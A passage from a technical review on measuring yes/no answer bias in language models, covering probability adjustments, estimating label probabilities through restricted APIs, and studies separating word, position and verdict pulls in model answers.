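By default, C is the entropy of the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, such as 95%. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, and exp(C) is roughly the number of tokens that are plausible candidates. The offset raises a token's score more when there are more plausible alternatives to it.

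In one example from Richardson and colleagues, the small model SmolLM2-135M gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after a prefix stating what a computer is not, and about 0.00003 after one stating what a computer is. The effective numbers of competitors are 53 and 61. Richardson and colleagues report adjusted probabilities of 0.58 and 0.001, but their formula gives about 0.23 and 0.002 with these inputs, so one of the printed figures or steps must be wrong. In either pair, the adjusted probability is much higher after the first prefix.

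ModelLog then computes how probable it is that a set of such propositions satisfies a logical constraint, treating the propositions as independent. Some constraints are easy to satisfy by chance. If every proposition had a probability of one half, "exactly one of these two holds" would be satisfied with probability 0.50, but "if the first holds, so does the second" with probability 0.75. The framework therefore rescales the result s against the chance value s₀:

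score = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

A result of 0.80 becomes 0.60 for the first constraint and only 0.20 for the second.

Richardson and colleagues tested open completions, but the running Yes/No example shows how their approach differs from renormalizing. With an offset of 1.5, chosen for illustration, "Yes" is valid with probability 0.79 and "No" with probability 0.53. These probabilities need not sum to one. The probability that exactly one of the words is valid is 0.79 × 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.21 = 0.48, which is slightly worse than chance and gives a rescaled score of −0.03. Renormalizing assumes that exactly one of the two answers applies. ModelLog measures how well the model's probabilities fit that assumption, but it requires another assumption, about C.

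The choice of the offset C can matter a great deal. One test is whether exactly one of two incompatible locations, such as France and Germany for Paris, is a valid completion. Gemma 3 12B beat chance on roughly 20% of these examples with the default offset, but on 59% when C was the logarithm of the number of likely tokens.

The results for negation were more stable across offsets. A model should accept a completion in exactly one of two contexts, the original sentence or its negation. With the default offset, twelve base models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families beat chance on only 16% to 23% of the examples, and other offsets gave similarly poor results. This is a reason not to assume, without checking, that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to one, even when each is properly renormalized. It doesn't show how the same models would answer a direct question about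 truth.

### When the interface hides the probabilities

All these calculations need token probabilities, which commercial providers don't always supply. As of October 2026, users can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though they may get fewer, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they switch reasoning off. Developers can do this with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so the strongest model in the guide offers no label probabilities.

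Google added log-probabilities to the Gemini interface on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Users can set how many alternatives the interface returns for each token, according to the Google Cloud documentation. A developer reports in the forum post *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface lacks these settings.

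Documented support for log probabilities can also fail in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.2 returned one top token per position, usually too few to compare two labels, but gave a server error when they requested two or more. These are users' own tests from a particular period, so anyone planning an evaluation should first try the exact model and settings.

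#### A truncated list

If one label is missing from the list of top tokens, its probability can be no higher than that of the last token listed. Suppose "Yes" has 0.90, "No" does not appear, and the last of the 20 tokens has 0.0002. "No" then has at most 0.0002, or at most the probability left over from the whole list if that is smaller. The renormalized probability of "Yes" is therefore at least 0.9998, and the log-odds are at least 8.4 nats. Entering zero for "No" would give a score of exactly 1 and infinite log-odds, which would make any average of log-odds that included it unusable. A scorer who pools several variants of a label has to allow up to 0.0002 for each missing variant.

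If both labels are missing from the list, label mass is at most 0.0004 here, but the ratio between the labels' probabilities is unknown, so the renormalized probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

#### Repeated sampling

An evaluator without token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. With k replies of "Yes" and l of "No", the estimate of the renormalized probability is k / (k + l), and its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

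√(r(1 − r) / (k + l)).

Only replies with a label word count towards k + l. With a label mass of 0.65 and r = 0.69, 100 samples yield about 65 usable replies and a standard error of 0.06. With a label mass of 0.05, they yield about five usable replies and a standard error of 0.21. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take roughly 3,300 samples at the higher label mass and 43,000 at the lower. OpenAI permits up to 128 replies per request, so drawing 3,300 samples per statement is feasible for a few statements but expensive for a test set of thousands.

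The share of sampled replies that open with a label word is an estimate of label mass. Sampling works poorly for probabilities near 0 or 1, because 100 replies of "Yes" and none of "No" are compatible with a "Yes" probability of either 0.97 or 0.9999. The temperature should be 1, and top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one, should be off. Otherwise the counts reflect an altered distribution, in which an unlikely label may never appear.

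#### Biasing the labels

When an interface hides probabilities but lets users add constants to logits, threshold queries like those of Plaud and colleagues are more efficient than sampling. Besides the constant that sets the threshold, the researchers add 50 to the logits of both labels. This renormalizes over the labels before the model answers, because it makes every other token extremely unlikely without changing the ratio between the two labels' probabilities.

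Each query halves the range of possible log-odds when its threshold is set at the midpoint. If the search starts with log-odds between −15 and 15, eight queries narrow the range to 0.12 nats. Near an even split, the probability estimated from the midpoint of that range is off by at most about 1.5 percentage points, compared with a standard error of 18 points for an estimate from eight sampled answers.

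A single query per statement can be enough to estimate calibration over a whole test set. Plaud and colleagues used different thresholds for different statements and combined the replies. Across eight model-dataset pairs, their estimates of the calibration error were typically off by 0.001 to 0.057 from the value computed from full probabilities. Estimates from one ordinary sampled answer per statement were off by 0.030 to 0.371, and those from eight answers by 0.002 to 0.044.

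This method completely conceals label mass. Adding 50 to both labels' logits multiplies their odds against all other tokens by about 5 × 10²¹, so a model that almost never uses the label words will answer with one of them as reliably as a model that always does. Sampling a few answers to each statement without the added bias would reveal the difference.

### Scores after reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the label depends on the reasoning it has written. Once the model has written "so the statement is true", the label is almost certain to be "Yes", even if the model could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The label probability then mostly measures how well the label agrees with the reasoning.

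To get the probability for the statement, one has to average over the possible reasoning texts c:

p("Yes") = Σ p(c) × p("Yes" | c).

Suppose seven of ten reasoning runs conclude that the statement is true and three that it is false, and each run assigns a probability of 0.99 to its final label. The probability of "true" is then either 0.99 or 0.01 in any single run, and its average over the ten runs is 0.70. The standard error of that average is about 0.14 because there are only ten independent runs, and more precise label probabilities within each run would not reduce it. Reading those probabilities therefore adds little to counting the final answers.

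Reasoning also makes the label prior harder to see. When the log-odds are 7, the probability is 0.999, and a prior of 0.9 nats barely changes it. The final label may therefore look unbiased even if a preference for affirming influenced the reasoning. Where the provider allows it, switching reasoning off restores a measurable label distribution, but that distribution reflects the model's immediate judgment, which may differ from the answers users receive.

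## Do language models lean toward "Yes" or toward "No"?

Researchers have found both leanings, depending on the model, the task, and what they count as an unbiased answer. Many of these studies start from human behaviour, because people lean towards "Yes" fairly reliably and a model trained on human text might do the same.

### Acquiescence in people

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites a 1999 review by Jon Krosnick that estimates the effect at about 10%. Researchers have observed acquiescence in political surveys, in personality questionnaires, and in young children. Guides to survey design therefore recommend asking "Is the weather good or bad?" rather than "Is the weather good?".

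Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, describe two explanations for why people tend to answer "yes". The social explanation is that people agree in order to please the questioner, defer to authority or avoid a confrontation. The distributional explanation is that people hear "yes" more often than "no", so it becomes their default answer. A language model learns from the distribution of words in text, so a consistent lean towards "Yes" in models would support the distributional explanation.

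The test is imperfect because post-training often rewards answers that people like, which may bring back something like social pressure. Bhatt and Ivanova also didn't count how often "yes" and "no" follow questions in the training text, so we don't know which default the models should have learned.

### An early claim of a "Yes" bias

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. They concluded that the models were biased towards "yes" and could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) disputed both conclusions in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*.

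Part of their objection was that the models and the human participants had done different tasks. The people pressed one of two keys, while the models replied freely and the researchers coded the replies. Hu and colleagues gave four models the prompt that the people had seen, which asks for C if the sentence is correct and N if it is not. The "Yes" bias disappeared in every model except the old GPT-3 model davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, but davinci2 and davinci3 remained close to chance.

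Hu and colleagues also compared the probability of each sentence with that of a version that differed only in the grammatical feature, without asking the models a question. The models almost always gave the grammatical version the higher probability, except in sentences with nested clauses, which people also judged poorly. The models therefore had information about grammar that did not show in their answers to the direct question.

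The C/N prompt both changed the answer words and ruled out free replies, so the experiment can't show which change removed the bias. But "C" affirms a sentence just as "Yes" does, so if the bias had only been a tendency to call sentences correct, it should have remained with the new labels.

*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) tested the same claim on logic problems, using the renormalized probability of "Yes". The models leaned toward "Yes" in ordinary propositional logic, slightly less so for claims that something is possible, and toward "No" for claims that something is necessary. All the problems used the labels "Yes" and "No", so a fixed preference for one word can't explain the reversal.

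### Leading questions from opinion surveys

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested for acquiescence with 176 questions from Pew Research surveys. The original questions offered two views, for example that the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The reworded questions began with a phrase such as "Wouldn't you agree" and stated the first view. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models.

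The rewording raised agreement with the first view by 18.5 points for Solar, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and by 11.1 points for the largest Llama 2 chat model. It lowered agreement by 11.9 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. The two smaller chat models showed no significant change. Most of the significant shifts were in the same direction as in humans.

Tjuatja and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the models did not respond like people. They tested four other survey biases as well, and no model matched the human pattern on all five. They also added typing errors and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found made no difference to people. These changes moved the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 8.8 to 13.0 points. The leading question moved them by a similar amount, 11.9 points, so that shift is weak evidence of sensitivity to social pressure.

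Braun also points out that "Yes" is ambiguous after a negative question. Someone who answers "Yes" to "Don't you agree?" may mean "Yes, I agree" or "Yes, that's right, I don't." In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested this with eight recent models in six languages. They had the models open with yes or no and continue with a full sentence, then compared the opening word with the meaning of the sentence. A fixed rule for reading the opening word disagreed with the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". An evaluator who reads only the first token should therefore avoid negative questions.

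### Too many "No" answers in reasoning tasks

*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite lean, toward "No". The researchers took problems in mathematics and logic, along with questions that require several facts, and turned them into yes/no questions about a proposed answer. For example, "What is 1+1?" became "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?". GPT-4 supplied the wrong answers for the false cases.

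The researchers measured the lean with precision, the share of "Yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that receive a "Yes". Both fractions have the number of correct "Yes" answers as their numerator, so precision is higher than recall exactly when the model gives fewer "Yes" answers than there are true cases.

Precision was higher than recall for most models and tasks. On grade-school maths problems, Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.518 and a recall of 0.163. About half of the proposed answers were correct, so these scores imply that it output "Yes" for roughly 16% of them. Gemma 7B leaned toward "Yes" on the same problems, with a precision of 0.546 and a recall of 0.837, which imply that it output "Yes" for more than three-quarters of the answers.

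Yu and colleagues traced the lean towards "No" to attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. The prompt told the model to answer Yes or No, so each head could give more weight to one of these two words. The negative attention score of a head is

Σ (a(Yes) + a(No)) × ln(a(No) / a(Yes)),

where a(Yes) and a(No) are the weights on the two words in the instruction and the sum runs over the positions after it. The score is high when a head attends strongly to the two words and favours "No".

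Between 74% and 80% of the 100 highest-scoring heads were the same across different types of problem. This suggests that these heads favour "No" whatever the question. The score summed over all heads also correlated with the model's confidence in "No" (0.36 to 0.63).

The researchers then trained the high-scoring heads on questions that the model knew enough to answer "Yes" but had answered "No". Mistral's recall on the maths problems rose from 0.163 to 0.782, but its accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 51.2%. The training had made the model say "Yes" more often without making it much better at checking the answers. Its precision was now 0.509, well below its recall, so it had moved past an even balance and now leaned towards "Yes".

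Every training example had "Yes" as the answer, so a rise in "Yes" answers is unsurprising. Training randomly chosen heads gave worse results, which is better evidence that these heads matter.

### Sixteen models on balanced questions

Bhatt and Ivanova used an even simpler measure of the lean:

bias = (number of "Yes" answers − number of "No" answers) / number of questions.

They applied it to two question sets where exactly half of the correct answers were "Yes", so an unbiased model should score about zero. A score of +0.16 means 58% "Yes" and 42% "No". One set had 2,100 questions about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other had 2,056 questions about a short context, such as whether Chao is helping Yan if he is making Yan's job easier.

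The 16 open-weight models came from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned toward "Yes" on general knowledge. On the questions with a context, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "No". Adding a one-line instruction and two worked examples made MPT lean toward "No" on general knowledge as well, and made Falcon lean toward "No" on the questions with a context.

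Bhatt and Ivanova take these reversals as a sign that human acquiescence is mainly social, since models trained on human text did not reproduce it. The results count against a single default answer that both people and models learn from language. But "yes" could be the more common answer to some kinds of question and "no" to others, and a model that learned this would also change direction between question sets. Patterns in the training text could therefore still explain the reversals.

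### Recounting Braun's "No" answers

Braun tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish. In the neutral prompt, models chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In other versions, Braun asked a yes/no question about the first option, or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the first option was right.

In English, replacing the neutral prompt with a plain yes/no question increased the number of "No" answers, equivalent to option B, by 31% to 203%. These percentages are large partly because some models rarely chose B under the neutral prompt. Models answered "No" to between 29% and 63% of all 3,394 questions, compared with 12% to 48% for B under the neutral prompt.

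More surprisingly, Braun claims that the models favour the word "No" even when it means agreement. When asked "Do you disagree?", where "No" stands for option A, Llama 3.1 8B answered "No" 1,390 times. Braun reports this as a 190% increase over the 479 times it chose B under the neutral prompt.

But a model that chose A 2,915 times should say "No" to "Do you disagree?" about 2,915 times if it is consistent. That is the relevant baseline, and 1,390 is less than half of it. Braun doesn't make this comparison, but it follows by simple arithmetic from his published counts:

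| Model | B, neutral prompt | "No" to the plain question | "No" to "disagree" if consistent | "No" to "disagree", reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,915 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,704 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 2,985 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 1,768 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 2,129 | 1,476 |

The last column is smaller than the one before it for all five models, by 653 answers for GPT-4o and 1,970 for Mistral. A pull towards the word "No" would make it larger. Compared with the neutral prompt, every model moved towards option B in both versions, by answering "No" to the plain question and "Yes" to "Do you disagree?".

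The models may also have misread the question. A model that treated "disagree" as "agree" would answer "Yes" to indicate A, which would also produce too few "No" answers. A real move towards B could produce the same totals.

The recount is less certain because the paper is inconsistent. Braun writes that his detailed results treat "No" as the positive answer to "Do you disagree?". If so, two of the tasks would contain 1,451 "No" answers for Llama 3.1 8B, more than the 1,390 reported for all seven. If the summary swaps "Yes" and "No", the last column should read 2,004, 2,660, 1,789, 3,125 and 1,918. "No" answers would still fall below the baseline for four models, though by only 44 for Mistral, and would far exceed it for Llama 3.3 70B. Either way, the counts do not show that all five models favour the word "No".

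#### Which format is the biased one?

Even the shift on the plain question is hard to interpret, because the model was also biased under the neutral prompt. In a task about limits on liability, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Cap" to 1,241 of 1,246 clauses, although only half of them contained a cap. The yes/no question produced more "No" answers, which corrected this lean toward "Cap" and raised accuracy from 50% to 80%.

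A better standard is the number of questions whose correct answer is "No". Four of the English tasks contain 1,400 such questions in total, and the other three have 618 questions altogether, so the number is between 1,400 and 2,018. On the plain question, Mistral, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o said "No" too often, exceeding the top of this range. Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B said it too rarely, though Llama 3.1 8B was only nine answers below the lower limit.

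Opinions have no correct answer to measure bias against. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) instead compared yes/no answers about value statements with ratings on a continuous scale. Average support fell from 74.5% on the scale to 60.7% when "Yes" meant support, and every model leaned towards opposing the statements. The difference could come from reluctance to say "Yes" or from overly generous ratings on the scale.

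### When the model lacks the knowledge

Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked whether the lean depends on what the model knows. Across four models and seven datasets, they tested each model's knowledge with prompts that let it say it didn't know, then sorted the questions by whether the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly, or abstained.

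The researchers put each question in a yes/no format and in a multiple-choice format. The multiple-choice version offered two options with the same meanings as "Yes" and "No" but spelled out their content, so the model could reject a claim without writing "No". For each format they calculated

Δ = accuracy when "No" is correct − accuracy when "Yes" is correct.

A positive Δ means a lean towards "No". On a balanced set, Δ equals Bhatt and Ivanova's bias with the sign reversed, and the share of "No" answers is (1 + Δ) / 2. The values below are averages over the seven datasets, with no supporting text in the prompt.

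| Model | Δ with knowledge, yes/no | Δ with knowledge, multiple choice | Δ without knowledge, yes/no | Δ without knowledge, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.099 | −0.185 | 0.638 | −0.154 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.335 | 0.115 | 0.830 | 0.264 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.150 | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.101 | 0.271 | −0.156 |

When Qwen lacked the knowledge to answer, its Δ was 0.830, which corresponds to about 92% "No" answers on a balanced set. GPT-4o said "Yes" and "No" almost equally often on questions it could answer, but said "No" about 64% of the time when it lacked the knowledge. Llama and GPT-4o leaned towards the affirmative option on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, so the lean towards "No" cannot come only from doubt about the claim.

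Song and colleagues define their negative bias score as half the difference between the two values of Δ. They report a positive score in 85.7% of the 28 model-dataset pairs without knowledge, which would be 24 pairs, but their results table shows 23. Mistral accounts for four of the five exceptions in the table. The score has the same weakness as Braun's comparison, because it rises when the multiple-choice format moves towards "Yes", even if the number of "No" answers stays the same.

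Supplying the relevant text reduced the lean toward "No", which supports the idea that models default to "No" when they lack knowledge. On yes/no questions where the models had no knowledge of their own, the text lowered Llama's Δ from 0.638 to 0.166 and Qwen's from 0.830 to 0.411.

Allowing the models to answer "Unanswerable" had an even larger effect. Qwen's Δ fell to −0.034, which removed its lean, because about 94% of its "No" answers in this group became abstentions, compared with 30% to 46% of its "Yes" answers. But about 60% of its correct "No" answers to questions where it did have the knowledge also became abstentions.

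When the models lacked the relevant knowledge, asking them to reason step by step raised Δ on yes/no questions from 0.055 to 0.332 for Mistral and from 0.271 to 0.419 for GPT-4o, but slightly lowered it for Llama and Qwen. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning tends to amplify negative bias, but Qwen's score on their measure rose only because its multiple-choice answers moved towards "Yes".

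One of their examples suggests how reasoning can lead to more "No" answers. GPT-4o correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether the author of a certain novel had attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it named the author, wrote that no information about his attendance was widely available, and answered "No" instead.

The link with missing knowledge may not extend to opinions. In the survey experiment, Tjuatja and colleagues found that greater uncertainty was associated with larger shifts in only two of nine models. They measured uncertainty by how widely a model's sampled answers spread over the options, and a wide spread can reflect mixed views as well as ignorance.

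### What determines the direction?

No single property of a model predicts whether it leans towards "Yes" or "No". Size doesn't predict it, since GPT-4o leaned towards "No" more than the much smaller Mistral 7B in Song and colleagues' tests. Instruction tuning seems to affect the strength of the lean more than its direction. In Bhatt and Ivanova's experiment, instruction-tuned models had an average bias 0.04 to 0.17 lower than their base models, but all the models in a family, both base and instruction-tuned, leaned the same way on a given question set and prompt.

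Adding worked examples to the prompt can reverse a model's lean. When Yu and colleagues added four examples to the grade-school maths problems, Mistral's recall rose from 0.163 to 0.763, with a precision of 0.548. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B also went from too few "Yes" answers to too many. On the logic problems, Llama and Qwen leaned towards "No" with four examples. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a lean measured without examples will stay the same when examples are added.

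The lean also depends on the form of the answer. When Song and colleagues listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options after the question, the lean towards "No" usually weakened in every model except Mistral. The options still contained the two words, but the model only had to choose between them.

Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, the yes/no question raised the number of Mistral's answers equivalent to option B from 163 to 522 but lowered GPT-4o's from 623 to 472. In Polish, it raised Gemma's from 144 to 916 and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 1,892 to 1,334. Braun tested only one task in each of these languages, so the differences from English may come from the task.

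Huang and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the same moral stories in several languages. They asked each question in two opposite wordings, such as whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Suppose a model judges an act wrong in 60% of replies, averaged over both wordings. With a bias of −0.11, it would say "Yes" to "Was it wrong?" 49% of the time and "No" to "Was it right?" 71% of the time.

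The average bias was −0.11, and it favoured "No" in all 48 combinations of model and language. *RBCorr* also found a moderate lean towards "No" in the 12 models it tested. In the moral stories, the size of the lean depended heavily on the combination of model and language, so a value measured in English may not apply to the same model in Korean.

This is the most consistent result on direction so far, and it comes from current models, but it concerns moral judgments. An act can be neither right nor wrong, so answering "No" to both questions can be reasonable rather than biased. The figure also doesn't show which aspect of "No" the models prefer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) addresses this by separating stance, position, word and verdict.

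## Is the pull toward a word, a position or a verdict?

When a prompt ends "Is this true? Answer Yes or No", a model that answers "No" writes a particular word, picks the option printed last, and rejects the statement. A lean toward "No" could come from a pull toward any of these. Repeating the question won't show which, because the three always occur together in this prompt. To separate them, an evaluator has to change the prompt so that the word, the position and the verdict no longer coincide.

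### Swapping two letters

Suppose A stands for "True" and B for "False" in a prompt, and the model gives A a renormalized probability of 0.80. The evaluator then reverses the mapping, and the model gives B, which now stands for "True", a probability of 0.55. The log-odds for "true" are ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 with the first mapping and ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 with the second.

If w is the pull toward the letter A in nats, it raises the first value and lowers the second:

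L₁ = J + w and L₂ = J − w.

Here J is the label-balanced judgment, the log-odds without the pull toward a letter. Solving for both gives

J = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 = 0.79 and w = (L₁ − L₂) / 2 = 0.59.

A J of 0.79 corresponds to a probability of 0.69, and a pull of 0.59 nats multiplies the odds of A by 1.8.

Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.675, which is slightly lower. The gap widens as the pull grows. With J = 3 and w = 2, the log-odds are 5 and 1. Their mean recovers J = 3, a probability of 0.95, but the probabilities (0.99 and 0.73) average 0.86. Averaging probabilities moves the result toward 0.5 but never past it, so both methods reach the same verdict. The choice matters to someone who uses the number as a confidence score. Averaging the log-odds recovers J exactly only if the pull is equally strong under both mappings.

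### Letters and positions on factual questions

Plaud and colleagues swapped A and B in true/false questions and measured the average shifts, which also put a lower limit on the pull in nats. A pull of a given size moves a probability most when J is zero, so the last column gives the smallest average pull that could cause each shift.

| Model | Average shift after the swap | Smallest average pull that could cause it |
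|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0 points | 0.08 nats |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6 points | 0.11 nats |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 points | 0.40 nats |
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 points | 0.47 nats |

The true pull may be much stronger than this minimum, because even a strong pull barely changes a probability already close to 0 or 1. Plaud and colleagues note that Qwen's probabilities cluster there, so its small shift is weak evidence that it has no bias toward either letter.

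The prompts always printed A on the first line. Reversing the mapping therefore moved "True" from A to B and from the first line to the second, so w combines a letter pull with a position pull. The two could also partly cancel. Separating them takes four prompts, with each mapping printed in both orders. In this made-up example, the first two rows repeat the earlier values:

| Options as printed | Log-odds for "true" | Components |
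|---|---|---|
| A. True, B. False | 1.39 | J + letter + position |
| A. False, B. True | 0.20 | J − letter − position |
| B. False, A. True | 1.18 | J + letter − position |
| B. True, A. False | 0.40 | J − letter + position |

The mean of all four is still 0.79. The log-odds average 1.29 when A means "True" and 0.30 when B does, so the letter pull is half the difference, or 0.49 nats. They average 0.90 when "True" comes first and 0.69 when it comes last, so the position pull is 0.10 nats. The letter therefore accounts for most of the original 0.59.

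Plaud and colleagues assigned the letters at random. This takes less compute than asking about each statement under both assignments, but it cancels the pull only in an average over many statements. Each single score still contains the full pull in one direction or the other, so anyone who needs a usable confidence for one statement has to ask under both assignments.

### What remains after the labels are balanced

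The label-balanced judgment J can still contain a verdict pull v, a preference for affirming or rejecting regardless of the statement. Swapping letters cannot remove it, because the pull stays with the verdict whichever letter stands for it. The evaluator also has to reverse the question by asking "Is this statement false?". Affirming now means calling the statement false, so v lowers the log-odds for "true" instead of raising them.

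If the balanced log-odds for "true" are 0.79 with the original question and 0.19 with the reversed one, their mean, 0.49, is the evidence term and half their difference, 0.30, is the verdict pull. Using the mean instead of the original question's log-odds lowers the probability that the statement is true from 0.69 to 0.62. This assumes that the model interprets both questions equally well and treats them as exact opposites.

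*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered as survey respondents with given backgrounds. In one experiment, they judged 210 value statements by answering 1 or 0. They supported 65.7% of the statements when 1 meant support and 58.7% when 0 did. The mean, 62.2%, is well below the 74.5% support in their ratings on a continuous scale, so most of the lean toward opposing remained when the digits swapped meanings. The pull toward the digit 1 was only about 3.5 points and was not distinguishable from zero in the researchers' statistical model. The prompts explained 0 before 1 in both versions, so digit and position again changed together.

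In the second experiment, the models classified 213 news headlines as positive or negative. They called 24.6% of the headlines positive when the labels were the letters K and L, with each letter standing for "positive" half the time. They called 23.2% positive when the prompt asked "Is this headline positive?", and 59.3% positive when it asked whether the headline was negative, so that "No" stood for "positive".

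The models therefore answered "No" to about 77% of the questions in one wording and 59% in the other. A constant pull toward the word "No" may explain part of this, but it should move the results by similar amounts in both directions from the K/L baseline, and they fell by 1.4 points and rose by 34.7. The shifts in these averages are just as lopsided in log-odds, at roughly 0.1 and 1.5 nats. Something about asking for the negative must also have contributed, perhaps a reluctance to call a headline negative when asked outright.

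### From "no to both" to a crossed design

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models often gave the same answer to a question about a moral dilemma and to its reversed version, and did so far more than people do. When a model answers "no" both to doing something and to refraining from it, we can't tell from its answers which option it favors.

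*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, by Haonan Huang of Princeton University, analyzes this finding. It covers ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The models answered 1,353,104 prompts about 20 dilemmas, mostly in July and August 2026. In each dilemma, one option does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to discuss the two about a vet.

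The basic unit is a flip pair, two prompts that differ in one factor. For the word pull, one prompt asks "Do you APPROVE" of the harmful course and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability of endorsing that course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

Here z measures the model's stance, and b measures its pull toward "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative). Suppose a model answers "yes" to "approve" 30% of the time and to "oppose" 10% of the time. Then p₊ = 0.30 and p₋ = 0.90, which gives z = 0.20 and b = −0.60. The model slightly favours the course but has a strong pull toward "no". A model that always answers "no" gets z = 0 and b = −1.

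Each question comes in two versions, one offering "yes or no" and the other "no or yes". The usual test uses only the first, and its result is the apparent bias. Crossing the order with the question splits it exactly:

b(yes first) = word + position and b(no first) = word − position.

Positive position values favour the first option. The word term still includes any pull toward affirming, because "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict.

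To isolate the verdict, the design replaces the words "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as A for yes and B for no. It independently varies the question, the meaning of the letters and their printed order, which makes eight prompts. Averaging over all eight cancels the effects of stance, letter and position, and leaves the model's preference for affirming. All pulls lie between −1 and +1.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict (A/B) |
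|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum thinking | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

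With thinking off, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything, mostly because of a pull toward the word itself and partly because "no" came last. Printing "no" first would have reduced its apparent bias from −0.91 to −0.48. Its verdict pull was close to zero, so it showed little bias against affirming when it answered with a letter. The evidence for this comparison is limited because only 43% of the planned yes/no prompt sets and 46% of the letter sets produced complete usable answers, and the letter result covers 11 dilemmas.

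Luna had almost no apparent bias but the strongest verdict pull of any configuration, with an interval from +0.27 to +0.58. The pull persisted at all three reasoning levels with five label pairs, including digits, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words. Sonnet 5's verdict pull appeared with letters and with digits (+0.25) but not with plus and minus signs (−0.10).

Nearly every configuration had some bias. Of 276 estimated pulls, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about 14. After a correction for the number of tests, and with effects of 0.05 or less excluded, 20 of the 23 configurations still had at least one significant pull.

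Two other measurements suggest that the flip pairs recover a real stance once the pulls cancel. In 24 prompts per dilemma, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was. They also stated a decision in their own words, which other models then classified. In the typical configuration, the free-text decisions had a correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and z. Two families of classifying models both found a clear choice in 22,471 answers, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same answer.

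### Is Luna's verdict pull real?

Balanced yes/no questions can detect a verdict pull, but they cannot distinguish it from a word pull, and they miss it when the two cancel. A model that always affirms would say "yes" to both "approve" and "oppose" and get b = +1. Haonan Huang argues that balanced questions cannot expose a verdict pull, because each offers an affirmative answer, but the formula for b does not support so strong a claim.

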